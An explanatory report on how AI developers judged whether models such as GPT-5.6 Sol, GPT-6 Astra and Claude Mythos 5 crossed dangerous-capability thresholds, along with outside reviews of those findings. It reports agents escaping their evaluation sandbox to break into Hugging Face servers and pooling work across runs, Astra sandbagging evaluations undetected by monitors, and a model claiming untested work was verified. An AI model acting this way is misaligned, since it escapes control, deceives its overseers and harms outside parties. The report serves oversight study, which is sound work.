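OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9 and rated the model High for cybersecurity, but below Critical. To rule out Critical, OpenAI had Sol look for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, with a large budget and automated checks on its findings. Sol ran research campaigns for several days and found credible leads, but it never produced a working exploit of critical severity against software in its standard configuration. OpenAI thought the main bottleneck was judgment about which leads to pursue. In outside testing by AISI, Sol finished The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it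 in 2 of 10. Irregular, another outside tester, reported that Sol had found serious new flaws in widely used products, though it solved none of the nine hardest challenges.

The events behind the incident had already begun by then. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training runs gained unintended internet access in late May. Agents reached the internet again during a cybersecurity evaluation in July, and on July 11 they were running code on Hugging Face's servers.

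OpenAI (2026) first attributed the break-in to Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The later account identifies the unreleased model as Internal Model 1, a research model of about Sol's size that OpenAI never meant to release. Internal Model 1 drove the main compromise, while Sol's agents reproduced one exploit and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Astra, for which OpenAI later said it could not rule out Critical capability, was not involved in the break-in.

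Internal Model 1 broke out during a capability evaluation. OpenAI does not appear to have published any rating for it. OpenAI's framework covers internal agents that substantially advance the frontier and leaves ambiguous cases to the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear whether the model needed a rating.

### Whether OpenAI revisited the rating

Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that several outside experts thought the models had crossed the Critical threshold. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that "a plain reading" of the definition supported this view. He also thought it could be disputed, because one route to Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear that the exploits in question qualified. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating.

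The other route, carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone, seems to fit better. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they found a way in through previously unknown flaws. But this was a large group of agents sharing discoveries, and Internal Model 1 carried out most of the attack. The incident is therefore good evidence that the group had something close to Critical ability, but much weaker evidence that Sol alone did.

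On July 28, OpenAI promised to take its findings to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee under the Preparedness Framework. Ten days later, it repeated that Sol had been assessed as High and gave the August version the same rating. The full account of August 26 includes no new determination for either model. If the advisory group reconsidered Sol's rating, OpenAI has not published the outcome.

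OpenAI left the published rating unchanged but strengthened its internal safeguards for models of that ability. It shut down and encrypted Internal Model 1, and it now requires monitoring whenever a model at Sol's level or above uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. This monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors.

OpenAI also says in its defense that, in later tests, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and scaffold, and it believes its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. These points are relevant to how dangerous the released product was, but not to the capability finding, which is supposed to describe what a model can do with such protections removed.

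Epoch AI argues that the models' ability should not have surprised anyone, since they had already found new flaws and taken over simulated networks in several benchmarks. The argument is largely persuasive, and it suggests that the problem was less a lack of evidence than the weight given to one negative result in deciding whether the models met the Critical threshold.

Evaluators would have had no warning from the score itself. ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198. According to OpenAI, the break-in did not improve the agents' score. By sharing notes, the agents also pooled computation from runs that were supposed to be separate, and a test that scores each run separately can't measure what such a group can do.

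The incident is weaker evidence about the effect of time alone, because Sol's rating was only two days old. The bigger change since the rating was in the conditions, which now included more agents, more computation, and a stronger model whose discoveries Sol could reuse. Other users could create the same conditions months after a release.

### Months of use without reported harm

Developers and their critics sometimes infer that a model may lack a dangerous ability because millions of people have used it for months and nobody has reported a disaster. METR gave some weight to deployment evidence of this kind for Claude Opus 4.6. The inference is sound in principle, but it shouldn't be based on the number of users.

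The strength of a year without known harm as evidence depends on how many people seriously tried to cause the harm. If ten capable people tried and all failed, the formula for repeated failures puts the 95% upper limit on their success rate at 26%. If only half of all successes would be detected, the limit rises to 52%. With 300 serious attempts and perfect detection, it falls to about 1%. For a pathogen, the number of serious attempts may well be zero, in which case a year without known harm provides no evidence about the success rate.

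For an absence of attacks to be evidence that a model is incapable, the model must also have been available without the safeguards whose necessity is in question. Sol's public users faced filters and account bans, so the absence of attacks could mean that Sol was incapable or that the filters worked. Epoch AI thinks the strongest models have mainly helped cyber defense so far, probably because access to them has been restricted. If so, the absence of attacks is a reason to keep the restrictions.

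Some harms also take longer to develop than the period on record. Novices in the Active Site trial spent eight weeks on a few laboratory tasks, so three months without an incident would provide little evidence about a biological plot. Incidents can also go unnoticed, and a company with access to its own logs could believe for weeks that nothing serious is happening. Agents at OpenAI first gained unintended internet access on May 26, but the alert that led the company to uncover the full extent of their activity came almost eight weeks later, on July 19. An internal team had seen signs of it in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what it meant.

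The inference works best for harms that many people attempt, that happen quickly and that are hard to miss. GPT-2's weights have been public since 2019, and anyone could fine-tune them. If the model could run large, effective hacking campaigns, somebody would very likely have used it for that by now. Ordinary fraud is another reasonable case, since criminals try new tools and victims complain.

For rare and catastrophic harms, most of these conditions fail. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its framework. It calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks but accepts that new risks may require safeguards against "harms that have never been realized." Even a well-founded record covers only the methods people have used so far. A developer with a closed model can keep extending the record and react if something changes, but people with open weights may already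 be using a method the record doesn't include.

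## How developers have decided when tests could not settle the question

A developer must decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold even when tests neither demonstrate a dangerous ability nor rule one out. The decision then depends on which default the developer uses. It can treat the model as having crossed the threshold unless it can rule that out, or as not having crossed unless the evidence shows that it has. If a model had a 12% chance of having crossed, the first rule would lead to stronger safeguards and the second would not. OpenAI and Anthropic have each used both rules, sometimes for the same model.

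### Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's first High ratings

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. According to a press report reproduced by Longterm Wiki, ASL-3 was for systems that could "substantially increase" the ability of people with a basic science background to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. For biology and chemistry, this threshold is close to the one Anthropic now calls CB-1.

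Anthropic ran uplift trials on acquiring biological weapons, expert red-teaming, long virology tasks, and a test of getting dangerous DNA past synthesis companies' screening. It still could not rule out ASL-3 uplift. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that Opus 4 had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons. He said a user could try to synthesize something like COVID, and "our modeling suggests that this might be possible."

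That was enough for Anthropic to release the model under ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, a bug bounty for people who find ways around them, and stronger security against theft of the weights. A precautionary finding reduces risk only to the extent that the developer carries out the precautions, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large gap in classifier coverage that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026.

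Anthropic (2025) found that Opus 4 did not cross the ASL-4 threshold for automated AI research. It still wrote a pilot report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, as practice for later models that would cross the threshold.

In June 2025, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and wider testing because its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. In July, two months after the release of Opus 4, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as High as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

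OpenAI did the same in cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, which it still describes as the first model it "treated as" High in that area. But it was less cautious about some of the safeguards. As described earlier, it held that certain extra protections were unnecessary because the model had not shown long-range autonomy.

### GPT-6 Astra

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended the precautionary rule to a Critical threshold. On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and it announced this the next day. It had only a few days of internal test results and some expert assessments, and it published no scores with the announcement.

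OpenAI immediately paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also put monitors on every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. These monitors read the model's reasoning and could trigger a security response.

On September 1, OpenAI found that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. Because Astra might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on the new set and, along the way, found and used two unreported flaws.

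Specialists then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. In the browser, opening a single web page let the attack run commands on the host computer. This is strong evidence, because Sol had produced only promising leads when OpenAI tested it for Critical capability in July.

The finding still required some judgment, because one of the two definitions of Critical requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and OpenAI's published examples cover only a few. Generalizing from a few successes is easier to defend here than generalizing from a few failures, since a mistake leads to unnecessary safeguards rather than missing ones.

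OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra on August 7, which was 25 days before it had the evidence for a positive finding. This precaution delayed parts of Astra's development and release. OpenAI also held back some large training runs until August 28, but that was partly a response to the Hugging Face break-in and would probably have happened whatever Astra's rating.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around safety training), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI also extended its monitoring for unauthorized actions to all external uses where the model has tools.

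OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that when testers instructed Astra to underperform on evaluations, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI stresses that it found this under adversarial instructions. The result matters for OpenAI's finding that Astra had not crossed the Critical threshold in biology, because sandbagging could produce a false "not crossed". It could not have produced the cyber finding.

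### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic moved away from findings that simply rule a threshold in or out with version 3.0 of its policy. Earlier versions tied each level of capability to a fixed set of safeguards, but version 3.0 says a developer should make a strong argument that risk is low. *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes it as the first model that Anthropic evaluated this way.

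Anthropic mainly justifies the change by pointing to a collective action problem. Its earlier policy promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Anthropic argues that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace of AI development and the world could end up less safe. It therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following those recommendations if other developers don't.

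This argument concerns what a developer should do after a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic has a separate reason for being less definite about whether a model has crossed one, which is that it can't specify in advance which evaluations would settle the question.

Anthropic's new policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all public models and any internal models that pose significant additional risk, including any the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. It combines analyses of capabilities, threat models and safeguards into an assessment of overall risk.

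In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that if the safeguards for a threshold are already in place, it may spend less effort determining whether the model has crossed that threshold, since the answer matters less to the overall risk. That is reasonable when the safeguards work. But an outsider checking a verdict of "low risk" then has to assess the safeguards and the threat model as well as the capability, and Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly over what counts as a good assessment.

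The policy change also altered a finding that Anthropic had expected to make. In November 2025, Anthropic left Claude Opus 4.5 at ASL-3. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5*, the decision was not trivial, and Anthropic expected to treat future models in practice as ASL-4 on autonomy. The new policy replaced that threshold with one about models that could do serious damage through misaligned actions in high-stakes settings. Anthropic accepts that the revised threshold applies to Mythos 5 and several earlier models, but argues that the risk is low because of how the models behave and how it monitors them.

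### A new definition of CB-2

Anthropic's hardest recent determinations concern CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The version 3.0 definition given earlier required only that a model could "significantly help" the kind of threat actor it described. Version 3.3 requires that the model could "functionally substitute" for the scarce human experts whose absence is now the main barrier. The model must enable a well-resourced team to design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

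ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification. The wording is stricter on models in one respect, because it no longer requires the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. But it is more lenient in the respect that mattered most for Mythos 5, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist.

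Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet finds that the model does not cross CB-2. Under the February definition, that uplift would have met much of the requirement for a positive finding, although Anthropic would still have had to decide whether the possible damage was large enough. An outsider comparing findings from different months therefore has to compare the definitions too.

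### Why Mythos 5 did not cross

Anthropic placed Mythos 5 near the border of the new threshold and said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. The strongest evidence of CB-2 ability came from the crop-disease exercise described earlier, in which teams of generalists using the model mostly beat teams of specialists. Several red-teamers also reported that the model had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

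A test of virus shells gave similar evidence. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied 1,000 unpublished variants of a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and the model had to predict which would assemble correctly. In some versions of the test, it also received training data from a related virus that could easily mislead it. Earlier Claude models did worse with those data than with reasoning alone, and Anthropic had counted this against them as a sign of poor judgment. Mythos 5 remained accurate with them.

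Anthropic treats this test and a similar one on RNA design as "necessary but insufficient" indicators of the ability to design new biological sequences. Failing them would have given Anthropic a reason to rule the ability out, but Mythos 5 passed both, so Anthropic had to decide on other grounds.

It found them mainly in two weaknesses that it considered disqualifying:

- The model had few new ideas. It recombined published knowledge well but rarely proposed anything that reviewers thought was novel, and its designs tended to be too complicated.
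- It had poor strategic judgment. It accepted the user's framing, carried out plans in which it had itself noticed flaws, and overlooked how errors build up over a long project.

These are better grounds than a low benchmark score because they come from experts who could press the model with follow-up questions. But they are still failures under one particular kind of elicitation. Anthropic expected better prompting and scaffolds to reduce some other weaknesses, including invented citations and forgetting constraints in long sessions, and it didn't count those among the most disqualifying. This resembles METR's rule that a failure with an easy fix should not count in a model's favor.

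Anthropic also gave weight to how hard the model is to use well. In its experience, getting the best scientific work out of a model takes expertise in both the science and the model, and performance drops quickly without that expertise. This is a good reason to doubt that a novice would get much help, but it is less convincing for CB-2, which defines the threat actor as a well-resourced team that could hire people with both kinds of expertise.

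### Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5

Three months later, Anthropic made the same finding for Claude Mythos 5.1. It repeated the crop-disease exercise with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best generalist team also beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

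Red-teamers rated uplift from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (the kind of rare insight a world-leading expert might offer). The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert had yet given any model a 4, which is roughly the level the CB-2 definition describes, but with a panel this small, one different reviewer could have done so.

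Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had not significantly improved on the two disqualifying weaknesses of Mythos 5, and identified two more. The model now almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misrepresented a real paper's conclusions, an error that only someone who knows the field would notice. It also misjudged how much detail a laboratory protocol needs and drew up plans that ignored limits on space or staff.

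The red-teamers had mostly worked with an earlier version of the model, from which Anthropic had removed the training to refuse harmful requests, so part of the evidence for "not crossed" came from that version. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses that decided the matter were somewhat worse in it than in the final model, and says this modestly lowers its confidence. The finding may well be right, because Anthropic could easily see similar weaknesses in the final model. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* separately criticizes how heavily the finding depends on such exercises.

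For Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, Anthropic relied largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and had not improved on several of the disqualifying weaknesses. Comparison saves effort when two models are similar, but a series of comparisons can miss a gradual change unless someone occasionally tests a new model against the threshold itself.

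### Safeguards without a positive finding

In all three cases, Anthropic added safeguards that the finding did not require. It released Claude Fable 5, the general version of Mythos 5, with new classifiers that restrict advanced biology research. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older, weaker Claude model answers instead. Vetted researchers can apply for fuller access. Anthropic kept the expanded safeguards for Fable 5.1 and applied them to Opus 5.5.

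These measures overlap with those Anthropic's policy lists for a model that has crossed the threshold. At CB-2, the company plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and it has in effect begun to do so. The formal finding therefore made less difference to most users than one might expect.

For models past CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect weights at roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organization RAND, which would stop most attacks by states. But it kept its existing ASL-3 security for Mythos 5. Anthropic estimates that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the model's full biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights, which classifiers do not prevent.

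Safeguards that a developer adds voluntarily are also easier to relax. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocks by about 85%. Anthropic aimed to stop blocking harmless work, and the filters still cover virology and toxicology, so the change may have reduced safety only slightly. Outsiders have no fixed standard for judging the change, because no positive finding required the filters.

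In November, OpenAI made a similar negative finding for GPT-6.2 Astra, rating it High but not Critical in biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes a slight decline on the tests for High and a small net gain on those for Critical. He doubts that the model is Critical but isn't confident, partly because it might be sandbagging. It shows more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it is being tested. OpenAI describes the release's safeguards as its strongest so far, but it had already rated the model Critical in cybersecurity and would have needed strong protections anyway.

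Google DeepMind's early-warning alerts place its approach between the two rules. In November 2025, it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert level for its first cybersecurity threshold but not the threshold itself. An alert lets a company start work on safeguards while its formal finding is still "not crossed". How much protection this provides depends on what the company does after an alert.

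### When models outgrow the tests

A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them or show the limit of their abilities. Suppose two models each open all twenty spreadsheets in the password test. One might fail on the next file, while the other might open thousands more. Their scores are still valid lower bounds, but they don't measure ability beyond the hardest task in the set.

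Saturation weakens negative findings the most. As long as a model fails some tasks that any dangerous model could do, a developer can cite those failures as evidence that it is below the threshold. Once the model passes them all, the developer has to treat it as having crossed the threshold or find another kind of evidence. Anthropic does the former for CB-1, writing in the Mythos 5 card that it would classify the model as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary."

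Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of July 15. SiliconANGLE gives the threshold for automated AI research as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic found that its models had not met this threshold. According to The Next Web, Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges into its products, and the company considers its research significantly faster as a result, but not yet twice as fast.

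Anthropic had less confidence in this finding than in earlier ones. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company's explanation that its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Anthropic also saw early signs of a possible acceleration. Model 2, an unreleased model covered in the report, was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, and staff were using both models heavily.

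By June, the automated test results were too high to rule out a dramatic acceleration. In September, Anthropic stopped running the tests for new models. Three other kinds of evidence now support the finding, and each has limits.

The most important evidence is staff experience. For Claude Opus 4.6, this included an internal survey, which METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* discusses. For Mythos 5, Anthropic reviewed 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version for mistakes that a competent researcher would not make. In 41 of them, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact. In 16, it reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't. In one case, it told an employee that a rebuilt report had been tested from end to end, but the report failed as soon as the employee ran it.

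Mistakes like these are good evidence that Mythos 5 could not replace Anthropic's senior researchers, which is one of two ways to meet the threshold. They are weaker evidence that it could not meet the threshold the other way, through a dramatic acceleration, because an assistant that makes a bad mistake in one task out of twenty could still save a lot of time. Many of these mistakes are also failures to check, which a better scaffold or some further training might fix.

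The second kind of evidence is a trend line. Anthropic combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index and checks whether new models' scores are rising faster than before. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (95% interval 157.3 to 165.4), and the highest-scoring version of its predecessor, Mythos Preview, scored 158.9 (156.2 to 162.8). Mythos Preview had jumped above the earlier trend, and Mythos 5 was above that trend by a similar amount, so Anthropic concluded that progress was not accelerating further.

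That conclusion depends heavily on one new data point. Intervals this wide are compatible with almost no improvement or with a large one, unless the errors for the two models tend to go in the same direction. A benchmark index can also saturate if models reach the top scores on many of its benchmarks.

Anthropic's third kind of evidence is a set of internal measures of how fast its research is going. These address the threshold most directly, but the company keeps many of them secret. They also detect a crossing late, because Anthropic looks for a "sustained" doubling in pace that it can attribute to AI, and it can't observe that until the faster progress has lasted for some time. A capability test is supposed to give a warning before then.

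Anthropic writes that external results for Opus 5.5 were consistent with its own finding, but this is weaker support than it may appear, because METR (2026), which did some of the testing, notes that it was not trying to verify compliance with any particular threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

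GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rates High for AI self-improvement. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding, because a model could reach OpenAI's High threshold well before the pace of progress doubles.

Saturation can also lead a developer to discount a positive result. Anthropic tests how well a model can plan and run a covert influence campaign against simulated targets. A version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets weren't people. Both concerns are legitimate, since a high score on an easy test may be weak evidence about real campaigns. But a developer that dismisses high scores on a saturated test needs a harder one, because otherwise no result could lead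 to a positive finding.

### Which rule each developer used

| Date | Model | Threshold | Finding | Default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 (known weapons) | Could not rule out | Crossed unless ruled out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biology | Treated as crossed | Crossed unless ruled out |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | Treated as crossed | Crossed unless ruled out |
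| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1 | Treated as crossed | Crossed unless ruled out |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | CB-2 | Not crossed | Not crossed unless shown |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Critical, cybersecurity | Not crossed | Not crossed unless shown |
| August 7, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Could not rule out | Crossed unless ruled out |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's models as of July 15 | Automated AI research | Not met | Not crossed unless shown |
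| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | CB-2 | Not crossed | Not crossed unless shown |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical, biology | Not crossed | Not crossed unless shown |

The last column is an interpretation, because neither company states a default for every threshold. Anthropic comes closest to stating one in its remark about CB-1. It might object that it has positive reasons for its CB-2 findings and isn't merely waiting for proof. But it says that Mythos 5 is near the threshold and that its own judgment is uncertain. Under the rule it applied to Opus 4, that much doubt would have counted as crossing the threshold.

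With one exception, Anthropic and OpenAI were precautionary about the lower thresholds and asked for more evidence at the higher ones. The consequences of a false alarm probably explain much of this difference. Both companies had been preparing filters and account controls before their first precautionary ratings, so a false alarm at a lower threshold would mostly inconvenience legitimate users. A false alarm at a higher threshold can delay a release or require security that the company doesn't yet have. The higher thresholds also describe more extreme abilities, which fewer models are likely to have, so the same ambiguous result is weaker evidence that a model has crossed one.

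The exception is Astra in August. A month earlier, OpenAI had rated Sol below Critical because Sol had produced no such exploit. The definition of Critical did not change between the two findings. Astra was a much stronger model, which may fully explain the difference, but OpenAI had also just learned that its models had broken into another company's systems. For biology, where it had no comparable incident, OpenAI later went back to requiring the evidence first.

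## Outside reviews of "not crossed" findings

Outsiders reviewed several of these findings in 2026. They mostly agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold, but often thought the developer's evidence was too weak to show it. The value of their agreement depends on what they could see, since some had only the public documents and others worked on site at the company.

### METR's review of the finding on Claude Opus 4.6

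Anthropic's first Risk Report, dated February 2026, judged the risk of a catastrophe from automated research to be very low. The main reason it gave was that Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, was not close to automating the work of the company's researchers.

Automated tests could no longer rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reports that the model reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal suite of AI research problems. It scored 0.613 on a second suite, where Anthropic could rule out a match only for scores below 0.6, a threshold based on the judgment of the suite's designer.

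Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The survey asked whether there was a more than 50% chance that, within three months, better scaffolding and tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. According to the Risk Report, none of the 16 thought so. They said the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organization needed to set priorities. They also estimated that it made them 30% to 700% more productive, with a median of 100%, or twice as much work.

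METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, notes that the lowest answer available to staff in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would both have chosen it. If all 16 had privately thought 30%, Anthropic would have got the same unanimous result, even though a 30% chance is far from ruling the outcome out. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

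Five of the 16 also chose a higher answer at first. Anthropic messaged them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure, but it noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic also followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other 11 may have misread the question too, but the follow-ups could correct only answers that were too high.

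One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" but still counted them among those who thought the model fell short. METR more accurately reported that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one didn't directly answer. Fifteen consistent answers are still few enough that, if they came from a random sample, the formula for repeated failures would allow up to 18% of comparable staff to disagree.

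The survey's wording may also have influenced responses. Anthropic told staff at the top that the survey was a main input for ruling ASL-4 in or out, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these problems minor and was more worried that staff might be bad at this kind of estimate. Its own randomized trials of AI's effect on software developers had made it skeptical of what people report about AI and their work, especially when people who hadn't spent much time with the model were judging the upper limits of elicitation. Anthropic was in effect asking staff to forecast the elicitation gap for the next three months, which is difficult even for people who study it.

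### From the survey to a verdict on risk

METR also questioned whether the survey had asked about the right thing. The survey asked about replacing an entry-level employee, but Anthropic's threshold also covers an enormous speedup in research that isn't fully automated. This could happen if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results, while people only chose the direction of the research.

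Anthropic's argument also uses AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields, such as weapons development. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see an argument for it. METR didn't investigate this in depth because it lacked expertise in fields such as biology.

Despite all this, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR writes that it would probably have disagreed based on the Risk Report alone. It relied mainly on outside evidence, namely its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared example mistakes, an analysis of how staff used the model, and results from its capability index. METR found these meaningful but insufficient without the outside evidence.

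Public use is better evidence here than it would be for a pathogen, because many companies want to automate research and would have tried, though some might have kept a success quiet. But none of this evidence existed when Anthropic made its finding. If the model had been more capable than the staff thought, people would have found out after it was already public.

### What METR could see, and what Anthropic could block

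METR had much more information than an ordinary reader. Anthropic gave it a non-public supplement with the survey questions, an internal review of the Risk Report, and some results from internal monitoring for faster research. From a previous review, METR also had five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR began its review on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and delivered the finished review on April 27. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review doesn't cover.

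Anthropic could have vetoed publication because the two organizations were still piloting the process, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. It had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR wanted future agreements to let the company make redactions but not veto publication.

Anthropic planned corrections in response, so METR wrote two versions of its review. The original covers the Risk Report as METR received it, and the updated version assumes the corrections. METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to describe the scaffolding improvements as "modest", as the survey had, so it dropped one significant criticism and one minor one from the updated version. It still recommends that readers use the original. Even if the corrections fix how Anthropic described the survey, they cannot show what the staff who chose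 "<50%" really thought.

After reviewing Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, METR acknowledged that it had taken many of the company's answers on trust, and that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. As a small example, METR could not compare the summaries of the follow-up messages with the messages themselves.

### A review of the CB-2 finding from public documents

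Anthropic's September finding on Claude Mythos 5.1 and novel biological and chemical weapons received a more limited review. MCNAIR examined the public evidence and agreed that the model had probably not crossed CB-2, but doubted that this depth of evaluation would be enough for more powerful models.

One of its criticisms concerns elicitation. In a test where the model has to work out how RNA sequences behave and then design new ones, Anthropic gave it two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens. People who took the same test could spend two to three hours on it. MCNAIR estimated that they had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. It priced a million tokens at $50 and a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, so the person's time alone would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens. (The lower overall estimate may allow for the cost of the processor.)

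MCNAIR recommended a larger token budget, or at least a curve showing how the score changes with the budget. At the same price per token, ten million tokens would cost $500, less than the three hours of an expensive specialist's time. AISI's results on hacking don't establish that a larger budget would help with RNA design, but MCNAIR thought the test still had room for higher scores.

A higher score on this test probably wouldn't have changed the finding, though, because Mythos 5 had already passed it and Anthropic relied much more on what its experts reported.

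The small number of experts is therefore a more serious problem. MCNAIR points out that fewer than ten people may have taken part in some of these evaluations, and that only three assessed chemical weapons. Suppose a model has the ability being tested, and each expert, working separately, has a 30% chance (an invented figure) of bringing it out. Three experts would all miss it 34% of the time, and ten would all miss it about 3% of the time. The chance of a miss falls quickly with the first few additional experts.

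Using more experts would also take more time, and MCNAIR expects evaluations that need so much human judgment to become impractical as models improve faster. It wants new automated tests that target the remaining obstacles to a catastrophic weapon. It says Anthropic had not added one for CB-2 since the RNA task appeared in the Claude Opus 4.8 system card on May 28.

Finally, MCNAIR found it highly concerning that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment for this threshold. For other risks, including those from autonomous models, Anthropic had given outsiders a version close to the final Mythos 5.1 before its release. For biology and chemistry, readers had to rely on the company's account of what its experts saw. MCNAIR could check whether the conclusion followed from the published evidence, but it could not find evidence that Anthropic had missed or left out. Its agreement adds less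 confidence than a second test would, because any error in the system card would mislead MCNAIR as well as other readers.

### SecureBio as reviewer and tester

MCNAIR's suggested minimum for outside review comes from a report by SecureBio on a recent Anthropic Risk Report. An outside assessor receives all the non-public data behind a determination, gets answers to follow-up questions, and publishes its own conclusion about the risk. The assessor doesn't have to run new tests, so this process could fit into a release schedule more easily than another set of trials.

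SecureBio has the expertise for such a review, but it isn't a complete outsider. It supplied the virology questions that Anthropic uses, helped develop the longer virology tasks, and advised the company on its threat models. That background should help SecureBio notice a badly run test, but it may be more likely to miss a route to harm that the threat models leave out, since it helped shape them.

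OpenAI gave SecureBio under three weeks to test GPT-6.2 Astra directly. SecureBio received access on October 26, 2026, and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated versions of the model on November 6. SecureBio finished its report on November 13, which left four days to act on it before OpenAI released the model on November 17.

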